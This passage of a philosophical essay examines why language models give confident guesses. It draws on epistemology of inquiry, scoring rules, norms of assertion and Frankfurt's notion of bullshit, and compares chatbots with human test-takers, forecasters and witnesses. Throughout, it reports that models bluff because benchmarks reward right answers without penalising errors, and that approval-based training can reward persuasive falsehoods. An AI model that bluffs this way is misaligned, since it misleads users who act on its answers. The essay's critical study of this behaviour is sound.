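The same formula gives sensible results for birthdays. With no evidence, a conclusion that leaves k dates open has a value of (1 − q)k/365, which is highest when all 365 are open. Naming a single date is therefore a mistake at any boldness q below the maximum of 1. Suppose a clue makes it 80% likely that the birthday falls in autumn. At a boldness of 0.3, "sometime in autumn" has a value of 0.725, compared with 0.70 for no conclusion and about 0.01 for any single date. Yet "sometime in autumn" earns no credit on an exam that requires the exact date.

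Error penalties alone don't fix this. In Hempel's earlier theory, the inquirer could either accept a complete answer or suspend judgement entirely, and most benchmarks that penalise errors offer the same two choices.

Olsson's argument against Levi can also be used to defend such benchmarks. If you ask what colour the liquid is, "red or white" doesn't answer your question. It answers what Olsson calls the modest question, which is what the strongest conclusion supported by the present evidence is. That seems right, and it suggests that exam questions and users' questions need different marking. A person who asks a chatbot for a date wants the date, but if the chatbot doesn't have it, an answer to the modest question is the next best thing.

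On Olsson's account, a complete answer ends the inquiry, while an inquirer with only a partial answer has reason to keep looking. A user may therefore not look up a date if a chatbot says "3 July", but still has a reason to check if it says "probably autumn".

### Is truth enough?

So far the fault seems to lie in the scoring formula, and an influential group of philosophers would agree. They hold that the only basic good in inquiry is accuracy, by which they mean how close a person's confidence in a claim is to the truth. The ideal is 100% confidence in a true claim and 0% in a false one. I'll call this closeness to the truth, to distinguish it from the share of questions answered correctly.

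Jim Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), argued that accuracy alone can explain why our degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. Suppose you are 60% confident that Kalai was born in the first half of the year and 60% confident that he was born in the second. If the penalty for each is the squared gap between your confidence and the truth, your total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever half is right. With 50% on each, it would be 0.50 either way. You could therefore have known without any research that your confidence was further from the truth than it needed to be. The model that Damani and colleagues trained still made this mistake on unfamiliar questions.

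The argument depends on how closeness to the truth is measured. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* notes that, under a rule based on square roots, someone can give 0% to both a claim and its negation, and no alternative is closer to the truth in every case. Many philosophers in this group therefore require a proper scoring rule. In *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace added that, under such a rule, someone who expects new evidence also expects to end up closest to the truth by updating on it with Bayes' theorem. On this view, an inquirer who cares only about the truth has good reason to follow the evidence, and binary grading encourages bluffing because it measures closeness to the truth badly.

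I think this is mostly right as a diagnosis of benchmarks, but incomplete. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who starts out 99% sure of 3 July for no reason will expect that confidence to score best, and will update properly on new evidence from there. To rule out such a start, an accuracy-first philosopher needs a further principle, such as choosing the starting point with the least bad worst case, which here is 1/365 for each date. But someone more willing to take risks might reject that principle. In one of Pettigrew's examples, there are nine rival hypotheses, nothing favours any of them, and a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good. Under the theory, an inquirer who puts more than three quarters of the weight on the best case should pick one of the nine and believe it. So an error penalty prevents guessing only if the inquirer also has a sensible attitude to risk.

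Greaves raised a stranger problem in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are deciding whether to come outside. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Otherwise, each will decide at random. Emily can therefore be exactly right about the ten children if she gives up one obvious truth. Most people think it would still be irrational for her to believe that no child is in front of her, which suggests that following the evidence isn't just a way of gaining true beliefs.

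Language models need not behave this oddly, but a total score does allow such trades. The theorems also assume a fixed list of claims, but a model chooses which claim to make, so it can score perfectly by giving a deliberately nonsensical answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward adds a point for being right, which in effect restores James's first aim.

### The road to Larissa

The main alternative view is that knowledge, or justification, matters in itself. The dispute goes back to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks why knowledge should be better than true opinion. A guide who has never been to Larissa but has a true opinion about the road will get you there just as well as one who knows the way. Socrates suggests that true opinions, like the statues of Daedalus, tend to run away unless we tie them down by working out why they are true.

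People may recognise this from questioning a chatbot more than once. But knowledge must add more than stability, since a model can give the same guess every time.

Clifford thought that a belief needs good grounds even if it turns out to be true. In his best-known example, a shipowner talks himself into believing that an unsafe ship is sound. Clifford held him just as guilty if the ship arrived safely. James disagreed with Clifford about religion, but observed that Clifford's standard applies in science, where only "truth as technically verified" counts.

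A lucky guess is a harder case for people who think a justified belief is simply one produced by a reliable process. Linda Zagzebski points out that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and asks why a true belief should be any better for having come from a reliable process.

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson answered in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009) that a reliable process makes further true beliefs more likely. Likewise, a model that correctly names the capital of France because its training text repeats such facts will probably get the next capital right too. A model that guesses a birthday correctly has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the next one. Both answers receive the same score, but we value the first more because it gives us reason to expect more correct answers.

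A well-known difficulty with this answer is deciding what counts as the process. The earlier model recalls 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40, with a 10% chance of getting each one right. If the process is "answering questions", every answer comes from a single process that is 64% reliable. If "recalling a fact" and "guessing" are separate processes, the first is perfectly reliable and the second is right only 10% of the time. Accuracy measures only the combined process, but a user needs to know whether a particular answer was recalled or guessed.

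Accuracy-first philosophers have a different reply to the problem of luck. They can say that a person who is completely confident of a true guess is in the best possible position on that one claim but got there by a bad decision, like a drunk driver who arrives home safely. On their view, a lucky guess doesn't need to be marked down after the fact, because a proper scoring rule makes confident guessing a losing policy over many questions.

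The two camps will often recommend the same thing to a developer with thousands of test questions. Both want a model that doesn't bluff, and a good penalty discourages bluffing whether or not lucky guesses still earn a point. They disagree about a model that is nearly always right for reasons that have little to do with the question it is answering.

### "Your ticket lost"

Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. I have no inside information, and I tell you, "Your ticket lost." I'm 99.9% likely to be right, but you could fairly complain that I wasn't justified in saying it. I should have said that your ticket almost certainly lost.

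Now suppose a newspaper prints football scores correctly 99.8% of the time. If I read there that your team won 2–1 and tell you so, nobody would object. My claim about the match is less likely to be true than my claim about the ticket, so probability can't explain why people would object only to the ticket claim. One common explanation is that the printed score depends on what happened in the match. If the score had been different, the paper would probably have printed something else. But my grounds for saying that your ticket lost would have been the same if it had won.

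In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson used cases like this to support the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. The rule also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is."

Jennifer Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) against the rule that you should assert only what you know. She describes a teacher, Stella, whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence supports it, so she teaches her pupils that humans evolved. She can't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey proposes that you should assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and only if that is at least part of why you assert it.

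Stella is a precedent for chatbots because her statements can be proper without expressing her own beliefs. Under Lackey's rule, whether a model believes anything would matter less than whether good evidence supports its answer and helped produce it. An answer that a model gives only because training rewarded answering would fail the rule even if good evidence for it existed, because that evidence didn't help produce it.

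The rules lead to different verdicts on the kinds of claim that models make. The table treats each claim as if a person had made it on the same grounds.

| Claim | Answer key | Threshold of 90% | Williamson's rule | Lackey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Right | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| A founding date copied from a reliable encyclopedia's misprint | Wrong | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
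| A lucky guess at a birthday | Right | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "She wasn't born on 3 July", said of a stranger | Right | Allows it | Forbids it | Open to dispute |

Williamson accepts that someone misled by a misprint has a good excuse, but he still counts them as breaking his rule. That may be the right way to judge a person, but it would be a poor way to train a model, which can't do better than follow its best evidence.

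The last row has the same problem as the lottery. A model with no information about a stranger can deny that her birthday is 3 July and be 99.7% likely to be right. It could do the same for every other date, ruling out the whole year. With a penalty of nine points per error, it would still score 355, from 364 right answers and one wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a stiffer penalty doesn't solve the problem, because however heavily we weigh errors, a big enough lottery makes it rational by this standard to believe of each ticket that it lost, even though we know that one of them won.

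Defenders of thresholds can say that there is nothing wrong with believing that your ticket lost, and that saying "Your ticket lost" is misleading only because you'd assume I had seen the result. I find this plausible for many everyday cases, and people tell their friends "You won't win" without causing offence. If this view is correct, better wording solves the problem. Even under Williamson's rule, I may say that your ticket had a 99.9% chance of losing, because I know that. A model that states its confidence accurately can therefore satisfy the strictest of these rules in cases where a flat answer would break it.

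A probability threshold represents well how the stakes should affect our willingness to speak. If someone sets the penalties to match the stakes, a model has to be surer to make a claim about a lift's weight limit than about an acronym. But the threshold applies in the same way whether the probability comes from facts about this particular person or from a base rate that would be the same for anyone. It also applies to each claim separately, so a set of claims can all pass even if they can't all be true.

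### Indifference to the truth

A confident unjustified claim can also be called bullshit, a word the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a technical meaning in *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The bullshitter does hide the fact that he isn't trying to be truthful. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people make the town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, so long as he seems sincere.

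Bullshit can also be true, which makes the term a better fit for lucky guesses than "hallucination". Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied it to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) and summarised their case in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When a person hallucinates, senses that normally represent the world have gone wrong. They argue that ChatGPT only ever tries to produce humanlike text, so a false statement isn't a failure at what it normally does. They call bullshit "soft" if the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone about its aims, and "hard" if it does. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

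Fisher thinks the charge that chatbots bullshit is broadly right but finds a flaw in the argument for it. If chatbots have no mental states, they may not be capable of being indifferent to the truth. Even if indifference is just the absence of concern, it is a fault only in someone who is saying something, and on the usual view a speaker needs intentions. Wind that makes a sound like "shhh" in the trees isn't bullshitting, because it has no intentions.

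Fisher proposes a definition of bullshitting that makes no reference to minds. A model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a statement that it hasn't first assessed for truth. By this definition, a model can bullshit but doesn't have to. In October 2023 ChatGPT told her a story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, given the same prompt, it said there was no record of any such event. Fisher took this as a sign that something had begun to check the answers, though she didn't claim to know the cause. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two conversations are weak evidence of a change.

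Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that applying Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to ChatGPT has implausible implications and that talk of bullshit undermines efforts to teach students to use the tools sensibly.

I doubt that "indifferent" is the right word, because different kinds of training disregard different things. Binary grading rewards truth. A model that maximises its score will give the answer most likely to be right, which Frankfurt's politician wouldn't bother to do. But binary grading doesn't penalise errors or take account of whether the model had any grounds for its answer. Training on human approval is closer to Frankfurt's description, because a persuasive falsehood can be rewarded as much as a truth, and the study that introduced the "Bullshit Index" was about this kind of training. It also isn't obvious that a finished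 model never tries to represent the world. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models could often predict which questions they would get right, which would be odd if the models had no sensitivity to truth.

Even if models aren't speakers, and so assert nothing and aren't bound by norms of assertion, I think the people who chose to offer their replies as information are still responsible for them. A user who asks for the weight limit of a lift will act on the reply whether or not the model counts as a speaker. A tribunal in British Columbia took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about claiming a bereavement fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

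### People guess too

Real people bluff too, so it would be unfair to compare chatbots with ideal inquirers. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew terms in fields such as finance and biology, including some the researchers had made up. The more expert people believed themselves to be, the more they claimed to know about things that don't exist, even when the researchers warned them that some of the terms were fake. Jung and Gonen gave language models much the same test with "entermolecule chemistry".

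People also guess in exams when wrong answers carry no penalty, and penalties do change this. Until 2016, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on questions with five options. A blind guess then earned nothing on average, and answering raised a student's expected score only if their chance of being right was above 20%. The rule therefore discouraged only guesses that were no better than chance.

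But the same penalty affects people differently. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave volunteers practice questions from an American history exam. Nobody skipped a question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well, and scored lower as a result. Katherine Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and David Klinowski studied the effect on a much larger scale in Chile, which had dropped penalties from its university entrance exam. They reported in 2020 that the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank after the change, and that the gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates. Tests with negative marking therefore measure appetite for risk along with knowledge. A benchmark with penalties may do the same with models, lowering one model's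 score for skipping too many questions and another's for guessing too often, even when both know the same amount.

### What keeps people honest?

Outside exams, people often benefit from sounding sure. Bluffers risk being found out, but how well that risk discourages bluffing depends on how easily others can check. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun studied this in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When participants could see how accurate their advisers had been, advisers who had been confident and wrong lost credibility. When the record was missing or cost something to look up, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded sure, so confidence seems to discourage checking. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with AI answers also suggests this.

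Political commentary shows how badly reputation can work when nobody tracks whether predictions come true. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, and those whom journalists consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Later forecasting tournaments, which scored every prediction with a proper scoring rule, had better results. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that training people in probability and putting them in teams made their forecasts more accurate, though the participants had volunteered to have their predictions scored.

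Courts let the other side question a witness rather than wait for a reputation to form. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested the effect of such questioning on mock jurors in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). At first the jurors found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted some doubt. After learning that each witness had got a detail wrong, they found the one who had been unsure of that detail more credible, because her error fitted what she had said about her memory.

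That works only if the questioning exposes the error. For his book *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), Brandon Garrett examined the trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. Eyewitnesses had often identified the wrong man in court with complete confidence, but in 57% of the trials with eyewitness testimony that he could study, the witness had earlier been unsure. Juries convicted even though defence lawyers had the right to cross-examine these witnesses.

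Scientists face an incentive similar to binary grading, because journals have long preferred studies that confirm a hypothesis to studies that find nothing. Some journals now offer registered reports, which they accept based on the question and methods before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the two kinds of paper in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. Researchers who choose registered reports may be testing riskier ideas, so the change in incentives may not explain the whole difference. Still, a gap this large strongly suggests that scientists also respond to how their work is judged.

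People who get credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones behave a lot like o4-mini, so a desire for truth isn't what separates people from models. The difference is that most people also face other tests. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, while language models are mainly evaluated with exams. A student who bluffs about a date in a history paper will usually admit ignorance when a neighbour asks which mushrooms are safe to eat, because she would have to live with the consequences. If a chatbot gives a user a wrong date, any loss of that user's trust doesn't change its next answer unless its developer finds out about the mistake and trains on it.
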